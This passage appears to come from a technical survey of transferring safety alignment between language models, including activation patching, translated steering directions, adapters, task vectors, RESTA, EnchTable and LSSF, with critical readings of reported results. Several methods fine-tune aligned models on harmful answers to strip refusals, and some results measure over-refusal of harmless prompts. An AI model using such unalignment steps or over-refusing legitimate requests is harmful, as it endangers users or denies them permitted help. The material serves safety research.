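3. Add the unaligned model's next token to the text and return to step 1.

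Ordinary activation patching changes activations while the model predicts a single token. Patching at every token tests whether the chosen neurons can keep a whole answer safe.

A separate model scored the answers for harm, giving safer ones lower scores. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, patching about 20,000 neurons gave the conversation-tuned models over 90% of the aligned models' safety score. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, they found nearly the same safety neurons each time.

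The 90% figure slightly overstates the patch's effect, because it appears to compare final scores, and some of the unpatched models already scored fairly well. Gemma went from −8.2 to −12.6 with the patch, while the aligned version scored −13.6, so the patch supplied 81% of the improvement seen in the aligned version. On HarmBench it supplied 71% to 82%, depending on the model. Base models without conversation training got about two-thirds of the way to the aligned version's score on BeaverTails.

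Transplanting recorded activations is more useful as a diagnostic than as a way to deploy a safe model. The activations depend on the text so far, so the aligned model has to process every token of every answer. An operator who can run the aligned model might as well let it write the answer, which would take half the computation and usually be at least as safe. Chen and colleagues list the need for an already aligned model as a limitation.

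Used as a diagnostic, however, the method led to a safeguard that takes less compute. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of the safety neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be harmful with 79.4% average accuracy on benchmarks it had not been trained on. An operator can use such a classifier to block harmful answers without running a second model.

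The experiments also suggest that refusals are hard to transfer on their own. Chen and colleagues trained one model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons that were important for both. When they copied these neurons' activations from the harmless model into the helpful one, the harm score fell by 8.3 to 12.9 points, but the helpfulness score also fell, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. The tokens that the top safety neurons promote include words about food, conjunctions and closing brackets, so the neurons are not simply a list of forbidden words.

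### Translating between architectures

Models with different architectures need a translation, and an operator can fit one without any harmful data. The operator runs both models on the same harmless prompts and records each model's activation at a chosen layer, often for the last token of the prompt. If the donor's activations form the rows of a matrix D and the recipient's form the rows of R, the best linear translation is the matrix C that minimises

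Σᵢ ‖dᵢC − rᵢ‖²

where dᵢ and rᵢ are the rows for prompt i. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

C = D⁺R

where D⁺ is the pseudoinverse of D, which generalises the inverse to matrices that are not square. Swapping D and R gives the translation in the other direction.

Suppose the donor's activations have two numbers and the recipient's have three. A question about cooking produces (1, 0) in the donor and (2, 0, 1) in the recipient, and a question about travel produces (0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The rows of C are then (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). If the donor's refusal direction is (1, −1), its translation is (2, 0, 1) − (0, 3, 1) = (2, −3, 0). Neither question was harmful, but C still translates the refusal direction because that direction is a combination of the donor's activations from the two questions.

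This condition may not hold in real models. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) fitted its translations on 1,030 prompts, while the activations had 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. With fewer prompts than dimensions, many matrices can fit the recorded pairs perfectly, and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest entries. That matrix discards any part of an activation outside the span of the harmless prompts' activations. The method can therefore carry refusals across only if that span includes most of the directions that refusals depend on.

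### Moving an adapter with Command-V

Command-V transfers a small adapter that someone has already trained on the donor. The adapter changes an activation h to

I(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ compresses the activation to eight numbers, and W₂ᵀ expands them into a change of the original length. Wang and colleagues write ΔI(h) for this change alone. The transfer has three steps:

1. Run both models on the 1,030 prompts, which come from LIMA, a small and varied set of instructions, and record the last-token activations at every layer.
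2. Match the layers by relative depth and fit translations in both directions. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so layer 14 of the smaller model goes with layer 16 of the larger one.
3. When the recipient reads a new prompt, translate its activation into the donor's space, let the adapter compute the change, translate the change back and add it to the recipient's activation.

Written as a formula, with h as a row vector, the last step is

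h ← h + ΔI(h C_R→D) C_D→R

Only the donor's adapter runs, not the donor. The adapter acts on the last token of the prompt, so the system applies it once per answer instead of at every token. Fitting all the translations for a pair of models took about six seconds on a laptop processor. For a transfer from a 3B model to an 8B model, the translation matrices contain 352.8 million numbers, but an operator could avoid keeping them by multiplying the matrices in advance. Because everything passes through eight numbers, the result would be an ordinary small adapter for the recipient, with fewer than a million parameters.

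To test refusals, Wang and colleagues trained adapters on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, some harmful and some that only looked suspicious. They then tested them on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 221 harmless lookalikes from the same benchmark. LlamaGuard judged the answers to the harmful prompts, and the researchers read the answers to the harmless ones. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

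| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no adapter | 36.85 | 31.30 |
| Attack success, adapter trained on this model | 28.55 | 12.20 |
| Attack success, adapter from the other model | 20.40 | 16.4 |
| Over-refusal, no adapter | 1.36 | 3.17 |
| Over-refusal, adapter trained on this model | 2.26 | 8.60 |
| Over-refusal, adapter from the other model | 4.52 | 14.48 |

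For the 8B model, the borrowed adapter worked better than direct training, but this result depends on when the training stopped. An earlier checkpoint of the 8B model's own adapter had reached 21.05%, almost the same as the borrowed one. For the 3B model, direct training was better on both measures. With the borrowed adapter, the 3B model refused 32 of the 221 harmless prompts, compared with 7 without it, so some of the added safety probably comes from refusing prompts that look like attacks, whether or not they are harmful.

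These gains are much larger than ALIGNBEAM's on WildJailbreak, but the conditions were easier. The adapters had been trained on prompts from the same benchmark, and the recipients were instruction-tuned models that already resisted 63% and 69% of the attacks. The experiment shows that a borrowed adapter can strengthen existing refusals, but not whether one could make a base model refuse, as ALIGNBEAM tried to do with Llama-3.1-8B.

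The two recipients also belong to the same model family. Wang and colleagues report that stronger refusals transfer less well between dissimilar architectures, and that some recipients, especially small ones, produce incoherent text after a transfer. They could not predict which donor-recipient pairs would work. An adapter that barely affects its donor also has little effect to transfer.

A more accurate translation does not necessarily transfer behaviour better. Wang and colleagues tried matching each donor layer to the recipient layer that gave the lowest translation error. This nearly always selected very early layers, which are easier to predict, and the transferred adapters performed poorly. The adapters performed better when layers were matched by relative depth, even though the translation error was higher.

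### Why should a linear translation work at all?

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation. Their hypothesis concerns models that share a tokeniser and learned from the same data. It holds that for some layer in each model there is a matrix A and an offset p such that, for inputs like those in the training data,

h_R(x) ≈ A h_D(x) + p

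where h_D and h_R are the donor's and recipient's activations on the input x. The reasoning is that both models learn the same features of text, such as whether it is in French or mentions dogs, and represent a text as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Let u(x) be this sum in a large space common to all such models. Each model keeps a compressed version of it:

h_D = P_D u + b_D

h_R = P_R u + b_R

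Undoing the donor's compression gives u = P_D⁺(h_D − b_D). Substituting this into the second equation makes h_R a linear function of h_D, with matrix A = P_R P_D⁺, plus an offset.

The compression is hard to undo. If the donor is small, different values of u can produce the same activation, and no matrix can recover the lost information. The translation is accurate only if the donor preserves the features that matter for the recipient. The donor may preserve a broad feature such as "this request is dangerous" but lose a subtler one.

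Bello and colleagues tested whether models share features using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a long list of features. They fitted a linear map between lists of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices of the same size.

This result is weaker than it looks. The test pairs features by their position in the two lists, but nothing makes separately trained autoencoders put the same feature in the same position. Feature vectors of this kind usually have length 1. If these do, the whole list has a norm of √16,384 = 128, and an error of 114 means the map explained only about 21% of the variation. A least-squares fit from 3,584 inputs to 16,384 unrelated rows would explain about 22% by chance. The random matrices may have had larger errors only because their entries were larger.

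In the more relevant behavioural test, Bello and colleagues computed steering vectors in the 2B model, translated them with a map fitted on ordinary text, and added them to the activations of the 9B model. They then asked the 9B model questions with two possible answers, such as whether it can pursue its goals better by being secretive. For most tasks, the difference between the two answers' logits was close to the difference produced by a steering vector computed in the 9B model itself, and the two sets of differences correlated strongly.

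The correlation alone is weak evidence, because both sets of scores come from the same 9B model answering the same questions and would correlate even if neither vector did much. The small error between them is somewhat better evidence. Bello and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work between different model families or from a very small model to a 70B one. They also note that concurrent work found mixed or negative results for maps of this type.

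### Safety directions for tool calls

A later experiment, reported in *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), did reach 70 billion parameters. *PRISM* studied models that can call tools to query databases, change records or send messages. Such a model can refuse in words and still propose a harmful tool call in the same response, so an ordinary refusal rate can miss the danger. *PRISM* counts a response as a violation if it proposes a valid call that would advance a harmful request. One test request asks the model to filter out trainee-programme applicants who went to public schools or live in low-income neighbourhoods.

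The donor's direction came from its own behaviour on 35 scenarios in five languages. For each prompt i, Bonás and colleagues recorded the activation Aᵢ just before the answer began. They also sampled four responses and computed the share that were violations, zᵢ. Within each language, the direction is proportional to

Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) Aᵢ

where z̄ is the average share. Prompts that often led to violations therefore count positively, and prompts that seldom did count negatively. Moving the activations against this direction should make violations less common.

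To translate the direction, Bonás and colleagues ran the donor and recipient on 1,024 harmless prompts and reduced each model's activations to their 256 main components. They then fitted a linear map with a penalty on large coefficients. The map's offset doesn't affect the translated direction, because a direction is a difference between activations and the offset cancels. This step required no harmful prompts. To choose the strength of the intervention, however, they tried several values on 17 further harmful scenarios and rejected any that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by more than five percentage points.

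The final test used 800 responses per condition from 40 new scenarios. The figures are the percentages of responses with violations.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 48.36 | 18.57 |
| Direction from an 8B model of the same family | 13.02 | 10.88 |
| No direction, but an instruction to refuse harmful requests | 4.38 | 0.75 |

Violations fell by 35.15 points in the Llama model and 7.65 in the Ministral model, counting only responses that the judge could label both with and without the intervention. Accuracy on ordinary tool tasks did not change for Llama and fell by 0.77 points for Ministral. The uncertainty is large because the 40 scenarios include groups of closely related requests, and the interval for Llama's fall in violations runs from about 20 to 50 points. The method produced no usable setting for Qwen3.5-27B. In 340 trial responses, that model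 proposed none of the calls that the intervention was meant to reduce.

The last row of the table gives baselines from a separate part of the experiment, in which the system prompt told the model to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests. This instruction reduced violations much more than the borrowed direction did, so an operator of these two models would do better to start with the system prompt. The direction might still help when an instruction is not enough. For example, Llama-3.1-8B committed violations in 53.92% of responses with the instruction alone, and adding a direction computed in that same model lowered the rate to 16.88%. Bonás and colleagues did not report results for combining the instruction with a translated direction.

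The measured effect also depends on the judge. The main figures use a DeepSeek model as the judge. With Claude as the judge, violations in the 70B model fell by 38.62 points, and with Grok they fell by 12.38. This gap is mostly because Claude labeled 53.62% of the original responses as violations and Grok only 18.25%. By either judge's count, the intervention removed roughly 70% of the violations.

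What the direction represents is less clear. Three random directions changed the violation rates by at most 1.63 points, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. But a direction fitted to whether the donor called any tool, harmful or not, reduced violations in the 70B model by 28.41 points, and even a direction fitted to shuffled labels reduced them by 17.55 points. Much of the effect may therefore be a tendency not to call tools in response to this type of request. Accuracy on ordinary tasks did not change, which shows that the tendency is not general. But those tasks do not include legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, so the over-refusal rate is unknown.

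This may be partly because the intervention in the 70B model takes place at the second-to-last of 80 layers. Adding a fixed vector so late is similar to adding a fixed correction to the logits, and it could work by making the tokens that begin a tool call less likely. The quality of the translation explains little. The map for Llama left about 60% of the variation in the larger model's activations unexplained, compared with 25% for Ministral, but the behavioural effect was much greater in Llama.

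Bonás and colleagues also computed directions in the large models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the model's own direction reduced violations by 29.92 points, slightly less than the borrowed one. In Ministral-3-14B, the borrowed direction did better when the strength of each was chosen separately (7.65 points compared with 2.76), but the model's own direction did better when both had the same strength (10.54). Borrowing seems most useful when the recipient misbehaves too rarely to provide examples. Even then, as the Qwen result shows, the operator needs some misbehaviour in the recipient to set the strength.

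All these results are based on calls that the models proposed. In a simulated environment that executed the calls, steering cut the share of tasks in which Llama-3.1-8B did harm from 59.5% to 41.5%, but the steering direction came from the model's own activations. Translated directions have not yet been tested this way.

### Learned layer maps and transferred probes

Command-V and PRISM pair each donor layer with a single recipient layer. This assumes that the two models perform the same steps at corresponding depths, which becomes less plausible as their architectures diverge. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train a small network called MATCHA to learn the correspondence instead. For each target layer ℓ, the network mixes the activations of all the source layers:

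x̃_ℓ = Σⱼ α_ℓⱼ xⱼ

The weights α_ℓⱼ add up to 1 for each target layer, and the network recomputes them for every prompt. A further step, the same for all layers, converts the mixture into the target model's dimensions.

Sudakov and colleagues trained such maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers mostly corresponded to early layers and late layers to late ones, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. Translation was worse when each target layer could use only its single best source layer. The maps involving Gemma were the least accurate and showed the least clear correspondence between layers.

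One measure of accuracy is how often a translated activation is closer to the target model's real activation for the same prompt than to its activations for other prompts. For models of similar size, this happened 54% of the time with Command-V's method and 83% with MATCHA. Most of the improvement came from MATCHA's trained conversion, since a version that combined it with Command-V's fixed layer pairs reached 73%. The learned layer map helped most when the models came from different families.

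A good translation also lets researchers reuse a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. Transferring a probe adds a warning system to the recipient without changing its behaviour. Sudakov and colleagues trained probes to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions in one model, then applied them to translated activations from another. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

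| Translation method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-V | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Fixed layer pairs, trained conversion | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

The transferred probes are better than guessing but make many mistakes. An AUC of 0.69 means the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer 69% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising questions that are difficult for any model, which would require less precise information about the recipient. The experiment concerned factual errors, so it doesn't show how well a probe for harmful requests would transfer.

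Translating the activations takes only about 0.06 milliseconds. The main practical drawbacks are that the operator needs access to both models' activations and has to train a separate map for every pair of models.

### From a language model to an image generator

Image generators use a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors that guide the drawing. In recent generators, the encoder is often a language model, so a safety direction from another language model can act on it. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took 1,000 pairs of prompts describing the same scene with and without unsafe content. One prompt might describe a man lying still on a pavement at night, and the other a bloodied corpse. They averaged the differences between the activations for the safe and unsafe prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

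They then fitted maps to each generator's text encoder on 27,000 harmless texts and added the translated direction to the encoder's vector for every token. One map was fitted with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), and another was orthogonal, meaning it preserves the angles between vectors. The table shows the percentage of images from 4,703 prompts that at least one of two detectors flagged as unsafe. Its translated directions come from Llama.

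| | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Random direction | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Direction from the generator's own encoder | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| Translated with ridge regression | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Translated with the orthogonal map | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.2 |

With ridge regression, the direction taken from another model worked nearly as well as one computed from unsafe prompts in the generator's own encoder. The evidence is strongest for the two Flux models, where a random direction had almost no effect. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction removed over 40% of the unsafe images, so part of the improvement there comes from simply disturbing the encoder.

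The orthogonal map removed the most unsafe content but often made image quality much worse. Poppi and colleagues measured quality with FID, which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a reference set. For Z-Image-Turbo, FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5 and the images matched their captions less well, so the unsafe rate of 0.2% is partly due to the generator no longer drawing what the user asked for. For Flux1-Schnell, FID rose only from 29.2 to 34.4, and the orthogonal map did slightly better than the encoder's own direction on safety, image quality and agreement with the caption.

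The method also reduced unsafe output from Wan2.2, a video generator. With the orthogonal map from Llama and a strong setting, the detectors flagged about 7% of its outputs on 286 unsafe prompts.

A single direction has to cover all unsafe content, from nudity to violence, so Poppi and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each category. This preserved more of the prompt's meaning at a given level of safety. The best version used the benchmark's own category labels to choose the direction. An operator's prompts would not come with labels, so the operator would first need a classifier to identify each prompt's category, and that classifier could also block the prompt.

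## Can alignment be added as a difference between weights?

Logit offsets and donated words keep a second model running, and an operator who changes activations has to do so on every run. An edit to the recipient's weights happens only once, before the model runs. The operator takes two versions of another model, one aligned and one not, and adds the difference between them to the recipient:

θ_new = θ_recipient + λ(θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

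Each θ is a list of all of a model's weights, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The difference in brackets is a task vector, which is a tuned model's weights minus its weights before tuning. The formula resembles the proxy-tuning rule but adds weights instead of logits. The result is a single ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than the original recipient.

### A two-weight example

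Suppose a toy model has only two weights. It adds the first to a total if a request is harmful and the second if the request is about medicine, then refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

| | "Harmful" weight | "Medical" weight | Refuses a harmful medical request | Refuses a harmless medical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 4 | −1 | 95% | 27% |
| Unaligned model | 0 | −2 | 12% | 12% |
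| Difference | 4 | 1 | | |
| Recipient | 1 | −3 | 12% | 5% |
| Recipient, λ = 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 62% | 8% |
| Recipient, λ = 1 | 5 | −2 | 95% | 12% |

The recipient is a medical model that answers nearly every medical question, harmful or not. Adding the weight difference at full strength makes it refuse 95% of harmful ones. But alignment had also made the donor more likely to refuse medical questions in general, and the difference transfers that tendency, so the recipient refuses more harmless questions as well.

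Unlike the toy model, which adds its weights, a real network passes the output of each layer through the weights of the next. Changes to different layers therefore interact, and a large λ can do more harm than good, as it did for the medical assistant that Seth and colleagues patched.

### Why the models normally need a common ancestor

The subtraction and addition only work if all three models have matrices of the same shape, which normally means the same architecture. The models' neurons also need to be in the same order. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change its outputs, so two models trained from different random starting points can do similar things with their neurons in a different order. A change meant for one neuron would then be applied to an unrelated one.

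Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and leaves each neuron in its place. Chhabra and colleagues found that refusal directions carry over between fine-tuned variants of an aligned model, which suggests that fine-tuning preserves much of the structure behind refusals.

Adding the difference to a new version of the model is harder. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) transferred the weight differences produced by fine-tuning from one version to another and reported substantial gains without full retraining. The transfer worked best when the versions were linearly connected, which roughly means that models with weights on a straight line between the two versions also perform well.

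Other methods adapt the task vector to a model with different pretraining. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) compute a few gradients on the new model to find which way each weight should move, then use the signs of those gradients to mask the task vector. This worked better than adding the whole vector or fine-tuning on a few examples. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) instead rotates the vector to fit the new model's weights, and tests this on image models.

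Models of different widths have no natural matching between their weights. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason, and considers how an update acts on each model's internal representations instead of matching the weights directly. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) starts from the way training produces a task vector. If a layer computes y = Wx, one step of ordinary gradient descent changes W by

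−η g xᵀ

where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to its output, and η is the step size. The layer's task vector Δ is the sum of these changes. Now suppose that a matrix A translates the donor's inputs into the recipient's, and a matrix B does the same for the gradients. Translating every term in the sum gives

−η Σ (Bg)(Ax)ᵀ = B Δ Aᵀ

so the operator can translate the finished task vector without repeating the training. The method estimates both maps from a single forward and backward pass over a small set of examples. It outperformed earlier methods on models that differed in width, depth and pretraining.

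The main results for these methods are on vision and language tasks, so it is unclear how well they would transfer refusals. As with translated activations, a map fitted on ordinary examples might miss what refusals depend on.

### Carrying chat tuning into another language

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022, in a method they called task arithmetic. Adding a task vector taught a model a task, and subtracting it made the model forget the task. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to English base models adapted to another language. Developers often adapt these models by continuing their pretraining on text in the new language, but they then also have to teach them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

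The chat vector is the weights of Llama-2-chat minus those of the Llama 2 base model. Huang, Li and colleagues continued the pretraining of the 13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the vector. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale. The model with the chat vector scored 7.03, compared with 6.13 when it was instead fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese instructions. Combining fine-tuning with the chat vector raised the score to 7.37.

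Adding the chat vector after Chinese pretraining worked better than starting from the chat model, which lost much of its alignment when its pretraining was continued in Chinese. The researchers gave the models Chinese translations of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1. The chat model with continued Chinese pretraining averaged 0.11. The base model with the same pretraining averaged 0.16, and adding the chat vector afterwards lowered this to 0.07. The test measured how models continue unfinished passages, so it is not direct evidence about refusals.

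The best strength for the vector depended on what the recipient had already learned. Another Chinese version of Llama scored 4.61 with half the vector and 7.07 with all of it. After instruction tuning in Chinese, the same model scored 7.58 without the vector, 7.89 with half of it and 7.86 with all of it, so a recipient that already follows instructions apparently needs only a small correction.

### Isolating a safety vector

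The weight difference between a chat model and its base contains everything that chat tuning taught, including how to be helpful. An operator who only wants to restore refusals in a specialist model would prefer a narrower difference. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, obtain one by making an aligned model unsafe. Their method, RESTA, fine-tunes a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removes many of the refusals but is supposed to leave general ability intact. RESTA then subtracts the unsafe copy's weights from the original's and adds half of the resulting safety vector to the specialist model.

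Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on versions of the chat model they had fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, programming or mathematics. The 100 questions came from CatQA, a set of harmful questions they wrote, so the fairest results are from three other benchmarks. For models fine-tuned with small adapters, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with an extra step, DARE, which randomly discards 30% of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges the rest. For fully fine-tuned models, the share fell from 9.2% to about 1.5%.

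In these experiments, adding the safety vector lowered task scores only slightly, by an average of 2.4% of their previous value for the models with adapters and 0.5% for the others. The vector was less effective in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, it lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4% for models with adapters.

### Adjusting the strength with MEAV

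*MEAV*, by Shahriar, Qi and colleagues, adjusts the strength of alignment through the weights, whereas DeRa does so through the logits. They used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct separately for medicine, finance and law, teaching it to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic answers to evasive ones. For each field, they subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to get an "alignment vector", which they added back at various strengths, including negative ones.

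The main measure, preference accuracy, checks which of several prewritten answers to each question the model gives the highest probability per token. With the medical vector at λ = 0.5, the expert answer ranked first for 95% of medical questions. At −0.7 the generic answer ranked first most often, and at −1.2 the evasive answer ranked first 84% of the time. GPT-4 also classified 75% of a sample of the model's own answers at −1.2 as evasive.

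A separate vector, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, raised the model's preference for the safe answer from 53% at λ = 0 to 93% at λ = 1. This is weaker evidence than a refusal rate, because a model can assign a higher probability to a safe answer than to an unsafe one and still write something harmful. Subtracting the vector, by making λ negative, gave mixed results and never made the model consistently prefer unsafe answers, so it did not simply reverse the effect of adding the vector.

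The vectors also affected subjects they were not meant for. At −1.2, the medical vector made the model prefer evasive answers on 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones, so using a vector to make the model evasive about one subject seems to make it considerably more evasive in general. Shahriar and colleagues tried to offset this by combining all three vectors at different strengths. When they wanted evasive answers in medicine and finance but expert answers in law, the best setting they report produced the desired preference in 46% of medical, 42% of financial and 78% of legal cases. A model trained for that combination reached at least 98% in every field.

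The reverse problem was smaller. Adding the medical vector to a safety-trained version of the model changed its preference for expert answers by 81 percentage points over the tested range, but changed its preference for safe answers by only 11.

### EnchTable

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, also make an aligned model unsafe and subtract, but they change how the unsafe model learns. In ordinary fine-tuning, every change to the weights alters the effect of later changes. EnchTable instead trains a linear approximation of the model:

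f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_s) + (θ − θ_s) · ∇f(x; θ_s)

Here θ_s is the aligned model's weights, and the gradient ∇f measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. In the approximation, the effects of separate changes add up, as they do in the two-weight example. A vector learned this way is meant to interfere less with what the specialist model has learned.

The method then scales the safety vector twice. The first factor makes the vector's overall size proportional to the specialist's own task vector:

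α = β ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ_safety‖

The double bars denote size, and β is 0.1 by default. The second factor, e^(−s), multiplies the safety vector by a different amount in each layer. EnchTable breaks the two vectors down into their main directions in that layer and computes the interference score s from how much these directions overlap. A score of 0 leaves the layer's safety vector unchanged, and a score of 1 reduces it to 37%.

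Wu, Li and colleagues tested three specialist models built on Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for the version of EnchTable that edits only the MLPs (the small networks at the end of each layer) in the middle eight of the 32 layers. All figures are percentages, and those for unsafe answers are averages over four sets of harmful questions.

| Specialist | Unsafe answers, no edit | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score, no edit | RESTA | EnchTable |
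|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 59.6 |
| Medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 73.8 |

EnchTable removed nearly all the unsafe answers with little loss of the specialist models' skills. By comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the official aligned model, gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time. RESTA did much worse in these tests than in its original ones and even made the medical model less safe. On a Mistral model, EnchTable removed a smaller share of unsafe answers, lowering their rate from 64.8% to 15.0%.

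None of the paper's eleven evaluation datasets tests over-refusal. A programming model that declined every question mentioning an attack or an exploit could still do well on both measures in the table.

The ablation on the programming model also suggests that the scaling step enlarges the safety vector, whereas Wu, Li and colleagues present it as a way to keep the vector from overwhelming the specialist. When they added the vector without scaling, the programming score didn't change and 80.6% of answers were unsafe, almost the same as with no edit, so the linear training probably produces a very small vector. The rate of unsafe answers was below the official model's only when the strength, β, was between about 0.1 and 0.14, and it rose again at higher values.

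EnchTable works on several architectures, but each architecture needs its own safety vector. For each one, the operator needs an aligned model to damage and subtract, and the base model the specialist came from.

### Low-rank safety subspace fusion

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, obtain the safety vector by ordinary fine-tuning, using 500 harmful questions with harmful answers. They argue that the resulting difference contains both a change in safety and an unwanted change in general ability, and that the safety part occupies only a few directions. Their method tries to keep those directions and discard the rest:

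1. Run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests and its own refusals, and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
2. Find the main directions in which these outputs vary, and keep the first r of them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Project the safety vector δ onto these directions and add the result to the fine-tuned model:

θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + α U Uᵀ δ

If the outputs varied mainly along (1, 0), for example, a change of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). The full method also gives the leading directions extra weight. It chooses r separately for each matrix, using entropy to measure how widely the variation is spread, so a matrix whose outputs vary in many directions keeps more of its safety vector than one whose outputs vary mainly in a few.

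The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on three tasks, in percentages. The medical score measures overlap with reference answers.

| Fine-tuning task | Task score, no edit | RESTA | LSSF | AdvBench refusals, no edit | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news | 86 | 69 | 85 | 4 | 51 | 100 |
| Classifying questions | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4 | 33 | 100 |
| Answering medical questions | 44 | 18 | 42 | 11 | 91 | 99 |

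LSSF's advantage over RESTA depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on news, RESTA reached 92% accuracy and 99% refusals, almost the same as LSSF. The training data appears to have included harmful examples, so the very low refusal rates before the edit are not typical of harmless fine-tuning.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the projection removes something unwanted. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. This raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.3% to 20.0%. When they added only the projected part of this change to the original model, it refused as often as the fine-tuned model and scored 68.5% on BBH. They conclude that safety has its own subspace, separate from general ability.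 Neither this experiment nor the classification tasks would show whether the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Copying whole groups of weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tried to locate the weights responsible for refusal by replacing chosen matrices in an unaligned model with those of its aligned counterpart. This is the same as adding the task vector with λ = 1 for those matrices and λ = 0 for all others.

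One pair was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it with safety training. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a model fine-tuned from its instruction-tuned version. The test used 30 prompts from each benchmark, all of which the aligned model had refused and the unaligned model had answered. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. Zong and colleagues read all the answers themselves.

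| Weights copied | TwinPrompt refusals | SGXSTest refusals | AdvBench refusals | Harmless TwinPrompt requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, all MLPs | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| RealSafe, all attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama, all MLPs | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama, all attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 5 |

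Copying the MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying the attention weights. A larger test of the RealSafe pair gave the same result, with 61 refusals out of 100 for the MLP weights and 8 for the attention weights. But copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen in the same way, compared with 2 for the attention weights. Only five harmless prompts passed the selection for the Llama pair, too few to show that its transplant was more precise.

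This comparison doesn't control for the number of parameters copied. According to Wu, Li and colleagues, the MLPs in Llama-3-8B contain nearly four times as many parameters as the attention layers. Some of the advantage may come from replacing more of the network.

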